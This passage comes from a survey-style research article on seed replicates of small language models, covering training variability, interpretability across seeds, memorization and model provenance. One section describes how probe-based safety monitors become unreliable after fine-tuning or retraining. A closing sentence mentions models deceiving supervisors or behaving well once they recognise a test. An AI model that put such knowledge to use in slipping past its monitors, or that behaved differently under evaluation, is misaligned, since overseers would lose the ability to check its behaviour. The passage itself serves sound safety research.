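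The 410M runs were irregular even without the two failures. Among the other eight, the timing of each of the first three transitions had a standard deviation of more than 20,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues do not explain this. Because 410M is the largest size in PolyPythias, we can't tell from the suite whether larger models are generally less regular or this size was a special case.

To test whether the maps predict how well a model will turn out, Van der Wal and colleagues counted the checkpoints each run spent in each state and used a linear regression to relate these counts to final accuracy. The fit was almost perfect at 410M, with an R² of 0.99. From 14M to 160M, the values were 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03. With only ten runs and up to four independent counts, pure noise would give an average R² of about 0.44, so the results for the smaller sizes are weak evidence that the maps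 predict accuracy.

The result at 410M is too strong to be noise, but it depends on the two failed runs, seeds 3 and 4. The regression puts seed 4 at 2.80 standard deviations below the average and seed 3 at 0.57 below, while the other eight seeds are between 0.29 and 0.49 above. Seed 4 accounts for about four-fifths of the variance, so the regression mostly separates one badly damaged run from the others. Maps built from the 31M, 70M and 160M models also predicted the 410M results, with R² values of at least 0.96, but they were detecting the same failures.

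Such maps did not identify bad runs early enough for a developer to save much compute by stopping them. Using only the first part of each run, van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict the outcome until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, when 84% of the training was over. The method also needs several seeds from the start, because it standardizes each run's statistics against those of the others, so it could not have mapped a model trained on its own.

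### Bias

A steady overall social bias score can hide larger differences underneath. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten 410M models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence expresses a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In every run, the score rose early in training and then stayed roughly level.

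The final scores ranged from 48.84% to 52.77%, a spread of 3.94 points. Without the two failed runs, which had the lowest scores, the spread is 2.02 points. Seed 4 also had the lowest score on StereoSet, a second benchmark of stereotypes. A researcher who had only that model might have concluded that the recipe produced an unusually unbiased model, when training had gone wrong.

The differences within categories are much larger. For stereotypes about physical appearance, scores ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%, or from a slight preference against the stereotype to a clear preference for it. The published scores are all consistent with a category of only 72 sentence pairs, in which case the whole range amounts to 14 pairs. Ten models choosing between the sentences at random would vary by about as much. The result is better evidence that the test is too small than that seeds produce models with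 different biases about appearance. Van der Wal and colleagues had also attributed the variation in their own bias scores to unreliable benchmarks.

Chance differences of this size still matter to anyone who uses the test. Yahia and colleagues also compared 1B models trained on DataDecide's 25 corpora, with one seed per corpus. Scores for physical appearance had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the corpora, compared with 5.9 across the ten seeds of one 410M recipe. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training text, but it suggests that seed variation alone could explain the apparent effect of the corpora on this category. On the full set of pairs, scores varied more across corpora (a standard deviation of 1.8 points) than across seeds (1.2 points).

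Post-training can add variation of the same kind. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds sometimes had a cognitive bias score near zero with one seed and a much higher one with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern.

### What a single run can establish

These results support much of the research that relies on one run. A researcher who uses the Pythia or OLMo checkpoints to study roughly when grammar appears, or whether a model learns common words before rare ones, can expect another seed to produce similar results. The same is true of a broad benchmark average, if the conclusion does not depend on a difference of a point or two. Replicating every large model to check such findings would be a poor use of compute.

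A single run is a much weaker basis for claims about particular answers. If two runs disagree on a third of a test's questions, some of the questions that one model gets wrong are specific to that run. This matters for safety because many safety failures occur on particular prompts.

Rare failures are the hardest to learn about from one run. At 410M, two of the ten runs failed, while none of the forty runs of smaller models did. The original Pythia 410M, which researchers had been using for two years before the replicates appeared, was one of the eight that did not fail, so its record could not have shown that the recipe sometimes fails. If it had been seed 4, researchers could have seen the loss spikes but would not have known whether the recipe or bad luck caused them. They face the same uncertainty about the loss spikes in LLM360's K2, because there is no second run for comparison.

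## Whether mechanisms found in one model recur in its replicates

Researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether a run with another seed contains it, according to *Position* (2026), which urges the field to study how models develop during training. Trott distinguishes recurrence of a circuit's function, position, timing and relation to other parts. These can recur separately, so researchers must decide which they mean before testing for recurrence.

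Trott gives the induction head as an example for which there is some evidence of all four. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict whatever followed it. Researchers have found heads with this function in models of various sizes. The heads appear at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths, and work with a second head that attends to the previous token. For a newly discovered circuit, researchers usually have evidence only of its function, and only in one model.

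### Attention heads

An attention head controls how much each token's representation draws on each earlier token. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's representations of the word in two sentences, then scored the model by how much of the variance in human relatedness ratings this distance explained. In the original Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the word before it, and this attention rose during training along with the model's score. Disabling these two heads lowered the score more than disabling two others in the same layer.

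Rivière and Trott then tracked scores and attention through all 154 checkpoints of the nine other 14M seeds. In every seed, attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. However, the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, so someone who checked only layer 3 of a new replicate would have had about an even chance of missing it.

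Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the original runs, so the study does not show that the heads' function recurs in the replicates. The agreement on timing is also limited by the checkpoints, which are a thousand steps apart at that stage. The 14M model is also poor at the task, explaining 15% of the variance in human ratings, compared with 52% for the 410M model. Disabling six heads in the 410M model had a far smaller effect, perhaps because other heads perform the same function.

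Trott found the same pattern for a simpler behaviour, attention to the previous token, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The behaviour emerged around step 1,000 in all of them, slightly earlier in the larger models, but the layer where it appeared varied. Trott again measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared whole sets of heads without choosing a task first. They trained 50 replicates of each of 24 small architectures with two to eight layers, and five replicates of each of two versions of GPT-2 Small, about 1,200 runs in all. For each head h in one run m, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run n:

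$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{h'} \overline{\cos}(A_h, A_{h'})$$

Here N is the number of runs, A is a head's table of attention weights for a prompt, and the bar denotes the average cosine similarity over the prompts. A score of 1 means every other run has a head with the same attention pattern.

Heads in the first and last layers had close counterparts in other runs, but heads in the middle layers often did not. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The 0.70 is probably an overestimate, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a positive similarity, and the method keeps only the best match. Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and most text people give to language models is longer than that.

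When Bali and colleagues switched the optimizer to AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, attention heads in the deeper models matched much better across runs, while the models' ability to predict text barely changed. So whether a finding generalizes across seeds depends partly on the training recipe, and researchers could reach different conclusions from two suites whose models are equally good.

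### Neurons, features and rotated coordinates

The earliest large comparison of this kind was of neurons, the individual units inside a layer. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 seeds and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart that responded to the same inputs. These neurons were usually easy to interpret, and some had identifiable functions, such as switching off an attention head.

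Later work has mostly looked for features instead, which are directions in a model's activations that may involve many neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector h from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$h \approx z_1 e_1 + z_2 e_2 + \dots + z_F e_F$$

The autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths z, most of which are zero, and its decoder holds the feature directions e. Training an autoencoder also requires a seed, which complicates comparisons between models.

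*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared just 30% of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 smaller autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature from one reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. These unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions and responded mostly to fragments of words and punctuation. Together they covered much the same region of the activation space in each autoencoder, which suggests that each autoencoder divides that region differently.

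How much sparse autoencoder features vary between seeds depends on what the seed changes. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of Pythia and GPT-2, trained every autoencoder on the same data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

These three studies measure the reliability of autoencoders, since all the autoencoders for a given layer are trained on the same language model. The studies don't directly test replicates, but they affect how replicates should be studied. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two replicates and the features differ, the cause could be the models or the autoencoders. Separating these causes requires several autoencoders per replicate.

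Few studies have applied autoencoders to pretraining replicates. The main one, McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), used the nine 70M seeds from PolyPythias. McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed, applied it to activations from the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Explained variance was negative from the third of the model's six layers onward, meaning the autoencoder did worse than guessing the average.

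McCann's explanation is that the seeds hold similar information in different coordinates. For example, one model might represent sentiment along a north–south axis and number along an east–west axis, while another uses the two diagonals. The second arrangement is the first rotated by 45 degrees, and each model works because its later layers read the axes its earlier layers use. Random starting weights favour no direction, so nothing makes two runs settle on the same axes.

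To test this, McCann ran the same text through two seeds and looked for the rotation that best lined up their activations, a calculation known as orthogonal Procrustes:

$$R = \arg\min_{O} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert$$

A_0 and A_N are the two seeds' activations, and O ranges over all transformations that preserve lengths and angles. After this correction, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, since their average distance from the identity was 31.99 and the expected value for random rotations in 512 dimensions is 32.00.

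The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence than they appear for McCann's conclusion that feature dictionaries are universal up to a rotation. On a tiny model trained on bracket sequences, McCann also gave an autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The autoencoder reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as high as for rotated activations from another seed. Two sets of activations can therefore produce a high score just by having similar means and covariances.

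A better test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both models. Rotation raised the average correlation at each layer of the 70M models from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, and no layer had more than about half its features above 0.5. The rotation recovers some real similarity between the models, but most of the variation in when features are active remains unexplained.

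Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. In the middle layers, autoencoders trained separately on different seeds had nearly matching decoder directions without any correction, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' coordinates were randomly rotated, the best matches between dictionaries of this size should have a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, in which case the match would not be evidence about the models.

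Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, is more stable across runs than the attention heads are. The rotation account does fit this finding, because their measure for the residual stream ignores rotations. Two models can therefore score as nearly identical even if a tool built for one would fail on the other.

### Steering vectors

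A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. McCann built three from one 70M seed, for sentiment, for a choice between names and for the size of numbers. Each was the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of 20 sentences:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{positive}} - \bar h_{\text{negative}}$$

McCann then added the vectors, unchanged, to the other seeds. Measured by KL divergence, they changed next-token probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in the model they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, which suggests that a vector for positive sentiment makes another seed more negative. KL divergence cannot show that, because it measures only the size of a change, not its direction. A simpler reading is that a vector expressed in one model's coordinates points in an arbitrary direction in another's,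 and adding it disrupts that model.

The bracket models support this reading. McCann trained five of them with the same frozen input and output weights. A vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights tie to a fixed direction, worked almost equally well in all five. Replicates trained from fresh seeds don't share such weights.

McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model but reports no experiment that does so. The closest test is in *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which used orthogonal Procrustes to translate steering vectors between different language models. Averaged over layers, the translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower on faithfulness than vectors made in the target model. If translation works that well between different models, it should also work between replicates. Checking this with the public 70M seeds would take little compute.

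### What checkpoints of a single run add

Checkpoints can show whether a mechanism stays the same while a model trains. In the original Pythia runs, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked a circuit that completes sentences such as "Ryan and Adam went to the store. Ryan gave the pen to" with the correct name, "Adam". The individual heads in the circuit changed, sometimes late in training, but the steps the model used to reach the answer stayed the same. Rivière and Trott saw a similar change in Pythia-14M, where disabling one of the two heads did more harm early in training and disabling the other did more harm later. If heads can swap roles within a run, it is not surprising that they are in different places in another run.

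Tracking features through training raises the same problem as comparing seeds, because separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would find partly different features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to several checkpoints. Each feature has a vector for each checkpoint, and the relative lengths of these vectors indicate when in training the model uses the feature.

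He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied this idea to the unembedding, or readout, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The score for token v is

$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$$

where h is the hidden state and w_v is the token's row in the matrix. Both change during training, so when a model starts to give the right answer, either could be the reason.

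He and colleagues separated them with probes that read the hidden state directly. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe could classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. A timeline based on outputs would correctly date the change in behaviour but put the learning behind it too late. This problem affects many studies of when abilities emerge, but not the timing of the attention heads in the Pythia seeds, because researchers can measure attention without using the readout.

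In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the readout reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. OLMo 2 7B had a similar peak 1–3% into its main training stage, but that peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12). He et al. also trained 31M models that differed in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, its features peaked earlier and the gap between probe and output closed sooner, while final loss hardly changed.

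Replicates alone could not have shown this, because all seeds of a recipe share its learning rates. If they agree on when an ability appears, that does not reveal which part of the recipe determined the timing. But He and colleagues studied only one run of each recipe, so they could not say how much the timing varies by chance. Their method needs only saved weights, so it could be tried on the ten PolyPythias runs at 160M.

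Models trained from different seeds can also reach similar results by different routes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how a small model's internal organization developed in four seeds. The large-scale structure was much the same in all four, but a group of tokens separated from the main body at one stage in only two of them.

### Monitoring a retrained model

Some safety monitors are probes that compute a score from a model's activations and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, for example when a prompt looks harmful. Researchers have tested how these monitors perform after a developer updates the model. This is an easier case than retraining because the updated model starts from the old one's weights.

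Even then, monitors often fail. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision left most monitors intact, but light fine-tuning frequently made them unreliable. The information usually survived, but the direction the probe read no longer lined up with it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that refitting a probe barely changed how well it separated the two classes, yet the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read positions within the text, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer.

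Probes can also keep working after a lot of further pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict how well a model would do on benchmark questions. A probe fitted at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the end of the run. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. McCann's autoencoder for a 70M model did not transfer between step 3,000 and the end of training, but step 3,000 is only 2% of the way through that run, when the model was still changing quickly.

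A retrained model starts from new random weights, so a developer should expect to lose everything tied to the old model's coordinates, including probe directions, steering vectors, autoencoder encoders and the indices of particular heads. The developer can keep the labelled prompts, the procedure for finding a mechanism and a rough idea of how deep in the network to look. If the mechanism emerged at a consistent time in earlier seeds, that timing also indicates which checkpoints to examine first.

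Refitting a probe on the old prompts is the safest option, and it takes little work if the developer still has them. Without labels, a rotation fitted on ordinary text might recover part of the old probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M by learning a map between their activations. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on code and on identifying languages, and retraining them on the transferred features restored their performance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by its similarity to activations on a fixed set of anchor examples. A rotation would not affect this description, because it leaves the angles between activations unchanged. With either method, the developer would have to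 set the threshold again.

None of these tests used a safety monitor on true replicates. McCann's 70M models were not trained to refuse requests. Chang and colleagues note that earlier research had compared refusal mechanisms within one run or between models of different designs, but never between runs of the same recipe. Their safety-trained models would allow a direct test at 1B. Researchers could fit a monitor to one of the three seeds trained on the same corpus, then count how many harmful prompts it misses in the other two, first with the monitor unchanged, then rotated, then refitted.

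## What checkpoints and data orders reveal about memorization

A language model has memorized a passage if, given the beginning, it continues the passage word for word as in its training text. To test for this, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence, had them choose the most likely next token 32 times, and compared the result with the real continuation:

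$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} \mathbf{1}[g_i = s_i]$$

Here s_i is the i-th token of the real continuation, g_i is the model's prediction, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A sequence counted as memorized only if all 32 tokens matched.

Memorization is a privacy problem when the training text contains personal information. It also matters for copyright. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) argues that legal decisions could depend on how much a model memorizes instead of treating all training on protected text alike. Memorization also matters to developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, because they have to leave the rest of what it learned intact. Wei and colleagues tried three removal methods on passages they had inserted into a model's training text, and all three also damaged the model's knowledge of similar passages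 it was supposed to keep.

The word-for-word test can miss memorized text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that models reproduce some memorized passages only some of the time, and cites estimates that models memorize anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. In one of Wei and colleagues' 8B models, passages repeated four times in training were measurably more probable, but a word-for-word test detected nothing until 16 repetitions. The test is also fragile. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they sampled from the 2023 study's lists, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

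The test can also err in the other direction, since a model may complete an easy passage that it never trained on. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, therefore define memorization as the difference that training on a passage makes:

$$\tau = Y(\text{trained on } x) - Y(\text{not trained on } x)$$

Y is how well the model predicts passage x, usually measured by the log-probability it assigns to x. A single run provides only one of the two terms, so researchers have to estimate the other.

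### Separating a passage from its position

Suppose two training runs each last 143,000 steps, the length of a Pythia run. Run A processes passage P at step 20,000 and passage Q at step 120,000, and run B does the reverse. The table gives invented log-probabilities per token at the end of training, where a higher number means a better prediction.

| | Passage P | Passage Q | Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
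| Run A | −2.5 (step 20,000) | −2.0 (step 120,000) | 0.5 |
| Run B | −2.4 (step 120,000) | −2.3 (step 20,000) | 0.1 |

A researcher with only run A would see that the model predicts Q better by 0.5, but couldn't tell whether Q is easier or just more recent. If recency helps both passages equally, the 0.5 gap in run A is the difference between the passages plus the effect of recency, and the 0.1 gap in run B is that difference minus the effect. The passages therefore differ by (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, and recency adds (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. If one run is better overall, the improvement cancels out because it affects both passages in that run.

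This calculation requires the exact data order of both runs. Checkpoints also allow a more direct comparison. At step 100,000, run A has trained on passage P and run B has not, so run B shows how well a model predicts P without having trained on it, which is the missing term in the definition of memorization. Run A supplies the same term for Q. Earlier and later checkpoints show how much each model learned from a passage and how quickly it forgot it. The comparison requires the passage to appear intact in both runs, which PolyPythias does not guarantee because it repacks documents for each seed.

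Researchers who only want to measure the average effect of a passage's position in training need just one run. If a developer shuffles the training text at random, thousands of early passages will be about as difficult on average as thousands of late ones, so any large difference in how well the model memorizes the two groups reflects their position. Much of the research on memorization relies on this.

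### Predicting what a large model will memorize

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues considered an engineer who is about to train a large model and wants to know whether it will memorize particular sensitive passages. They tested two kinds of low-compute forecast, one based on smaller, fully trained models and the other on early checkpoints of the large model. They chose Pythia because its models share a public data order.

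Precision is the share of predicted passages that the large model memorizes, and recall is the share of its memorized passages that the forecast predicts. Recall matters more to the engineer, because if the forecast misses a passage, the engineer pays for a large model that leaks it. The table shows some of Biderman and colleagues' results for Pythia-12B, with compute estimated from parameters times tokens.

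| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint, 16% of training | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B checkpoint, 58% of training | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint, 86% of training | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

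If a model trained with less compute memorizes a passage, the large model almost certainly will too, but the engineer cannot assume a passage is safe just because the first model did not memorize it. For the same compute, the finished 6.9B model had higher recall than a checkpoint of the 12B model, although the comparison is rough because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences. An early draft reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. *Position* still describes checkpoints as better predictors than smaller finished models, which the corrected figures do not support at these amounts of compute.

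The comparison lacks a second 12B run. If a second run memorized only 80% of the passages that the first one did, the 6.9B model would be about as good a predictor as another 12B model, and much of the apparent failure would be due to chance in training. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. The study filtered memorized sequences out of the training text, retrained the model and found that it could still complete some of them. Repeated retraining on the same filtered text produced a similar number of these sequences each time, but the lists shared a common core and otherwise differed. Lists of ordinary memorized passages may overlap more, because the model has trained on exact copies of them. The ten PolyPythias runs would allow a direct test at 410M.

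Eichin and colleagues recently predicted memorization from much earlier in training. They took 64 passages that Pythia-1B had memorized and 64 that it had not, and trained a simple classifier on measurements from a single checkpoint. At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, the classifier was right 90.6% of the time. But half of these passages were memorized, and the share in real training text is far lower. If one passage in a hundred were memorized and the error rate stayed the same for both groups, only about one in eleven of the passages it flagged would be memorized. *Position* still lists predicting specific memorized sequences as an open problem.

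It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Among passages that occur at most five times in the training text, the memorized ones already had lower loss than the others by step 1,000. By then the model had processed less than 1% of its training text, so most of these passages would not yet have appeared in training. The memorized passages may have been easier to predict from the start, or may have resembled other text the model had already processed. A second run with a different data order would help separate these explanations from the effect of training on the passages themselves.

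Early checkpoints also helped Eichin and colleagues identify a tiny share of the weights that contributed most to memorization, which they then set to zero in the finished model. At each model size they tested, up to 2.8B parameters, they found a set of weights whose removal stopped the model from reciting the sampled passages while barely changing its loss on the other passages. They do not know how this affects the model's other abilities, so it is not yet a method for removing dangerous knowledge.

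### Whether the order of the text matters

In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to memorize text that comes later in training, and found no such effect. Memorized sequences appeared scattered through the training order at a constant rate, as in a Poisson process. Later studies with other methods overturned this conclusion.

Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics that compares how two groups change over time. For a group of sequences that the model processes at step g, they estimated memorization at a later checkpoint c as

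$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big]$$

The first bracket is the average improvement on these sequences since just before the model trained on them. The second is the improvement on held-out text over the same period. For example, if the trained sequences improve by 0.20 and the held-out ones by 0.08, memorization is 0.12. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the first.

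Lesci and colleagues applied the method to about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, using Pythia's checkpoints from its first pass through the text. The immediate gain from a sequence was greatest when the learning rate was high, but the model also forgot more of what it had learned during that period. By the end of the pass, it had memorized the most recent text best. Larger models memorized more and forgot less, and the pattern in the 410M model predicted the pattern in the 12B model well. Lesci and colleagues attribute their disagreement with *Pythia* to differences in measures and statistics. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also found that data order had strong effects when it measured models' loss on their own training batches.

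Lesci and colleagues contrast their method with the older approach of training many models, some with a passage and some without it. The older approach averages over initializations and data orders, so it measures how strongly an architecture tends to memorize that passage. Their method measures memorization in one particular model, but only as an average over a group of passages. A court examining a deployed model would need evidence about that model, while a developer choosing a training recipe would want to know how much models trained that way usually memorize.

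Wei and colleagues studied memorization more directly by controlling what each model trained on. Their Hubble suite pairs standard models with "perturbed" ones, whose training text also contains book passages, biographies and test questions. They decided at random whether to insert each item and how often, up to 256 times. Their main 1B and 8B models trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and nearly all kinds of inserted text were harder to recover from models trained on the larger corpus. In six further 1B runs, they inserted the material only during a particular half or quarter of training. The model that received it in the first quarter did not retain it, while the one that received it in the last quarter memorized more than a model that received it throughout. Each timing had only one run, but ordinary variation between seeds is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

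Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to place sensitive text early. This may work less well within a short final stage of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) inserted documents into OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, a final stage of 50 billion tokens in which the learning rate falls to zero. By the end, documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps retained only 21% of their peak effect. Yet a document's position made little difference to its final effect, because early documents had larger effects to begin with. The final weights alone would not have shown how much the model had forgotten.

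Even when researchers insert passages at chosen points in training, they cannot guarantee that the model sees those passages only then. *Apertus* (2025) inserted book passages during two known periods of an open model's training run on 15 trillion tokens. Of 10,672 passages tested, the model closely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays that also appeared repeatedly elsewhere in the training text.

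### Tracing a model's origin

A model's memory of its training order can also identify the run it came from. Suppose a developer suspects that a company has built a chatbot on its open model in violation of the licence. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, propose that the developer take a random sample of its training sequences, obtain the probability that the suspect model assigns to each, and calculate the rank correlation

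$$\rho\big(\log \mu(x_i),\; t_i\big)$$

where μ(x_i) is the probability of sequence x_i and t_i is the step at which the developer's run processed it. A model from an independent run has no connection with the developer's random shuffle, so any correlation would be due to chance. The developer can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the suspect model were independent.

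Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of at most 10^−8 in all but six cases. The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. It also revealed an apparent mistake in Pythia, where the 2.8B model that should have trained on the Pile without duplicates seems to have trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60). Outsiders could not have checked the documentation this way without the published data orders.

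The basic test needs only one run. If an independent model trained on nearly the same text in a different order is also available, subtracting its log-probabilities removes much of the difference in difficulty between sequences. This cut the number of tokens needed about tenfold.

Additional runs help more when the developer has only some text and no access to the model that wrote it. A method that requires no retraining needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. An alternative method repeats the last part of training with the data in new orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained copies. Ai2 had already released three versions of OLMo 2 7B that finished training on different shuffles of the same data. Using these versions, the test reached a median p-value of about 0.001 with 640 tokens, though results varied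 widely because there were only two models for comparison.

### What additional runs contribute

Most of these findings required only one run of each recipe and a known data order. This is true of the forecasts for Pythia-12B, the work of Eichin and colleagues and of Lesci and colleagues, and the basic test of a model's origin, none of which used the extra seeds in PolyPythias. Hubble has many runs, but it compares training texts or model sizes, not seeds. For average effects, then, the research supports the view that one fully documented run is enough.

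Additional runs are more useful for membership inference, which means deciding whether a model was trained on a particular document. Banaei and colleagues formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into OLMo's mid-training data. They repeated Ai2's original run with the same data order, replacing only the text where they inserted the documents. They could then use the original run to see how well the model would have predicted each document without training on it.

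This comparison was necessary because the insertions also changed the model's predictions on documents outside the training text. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became more predictable by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms), probably because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper added only 0.023 nats per token beyond such general changes. Better prediction of a paper is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on it.

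With the original run as a reference, the test had an AUROC of 0.767 for documents that the model had trained on once. Ai2's run with a different data order gave 92% of the same advantage over guessing. To detect training on a collection of documents with 80% probability, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs with the original run, 14 with the other order, and 87 with only the checkpoint from before mid-training. One extra run thus provided nearly all the available benefit. However, the runs shared all their earlier training, so a replicate trained from scratch might be a poorer reference. Even with the best reference, the test was unreliable for individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents outside the training text, it caught only 3.8% of those inside it.

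Adding reference models does not solve this problem. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on random subsets of a large corpus. Under typical training conditions, the attacks' AUROC stayed below 0.7 even with 128 reference models, and doubling that number barely raised it.

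In an ordinary multi-seed suite, all the finished models have trained on the same text, so only intermediate checkpoints can serve as these reference models. A checkpoint from a run that has not yet reached a passage can be the reference for a checkpoint from the same step of a run that has, provided that no copy of the passage appeared earlier in the first run's data. This requires the suite to release its intermediate checkpoints and data orders, however many seeds it contains.

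## Whether small public suites inform us about frontier models

Public replicates are mostly base models with 1B parameters or fewer, and even the safety-trained ones that Chang and colleagues used to study refusals have at most 1B. Safety researchers worry most about behaviour that appears in much larger models after post-training, such as deceiving a supervisor to finish a task or behaving well because the model has recognized a test. More seeds of small models will not help if those models never behave this way. A checkpoint saved partway through training may also be a poor guide even to a finished model of the same size.

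### Checkpoints and finished models

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie et al., 2025) tested whether a checkpoint can stand in for a finished model. The researchers trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each to the end of its schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. They then fine-tuned all four on 100,000 question-and-answer examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows each model's accuracy on general benchmarks before fine-tuning and the percentage of the MATH problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts afterwards.

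| Tokens | Model | General benchmarks | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Finished run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion | Checkpoint from the longer run | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion | Finished run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion | Checkpoint from the longer run | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

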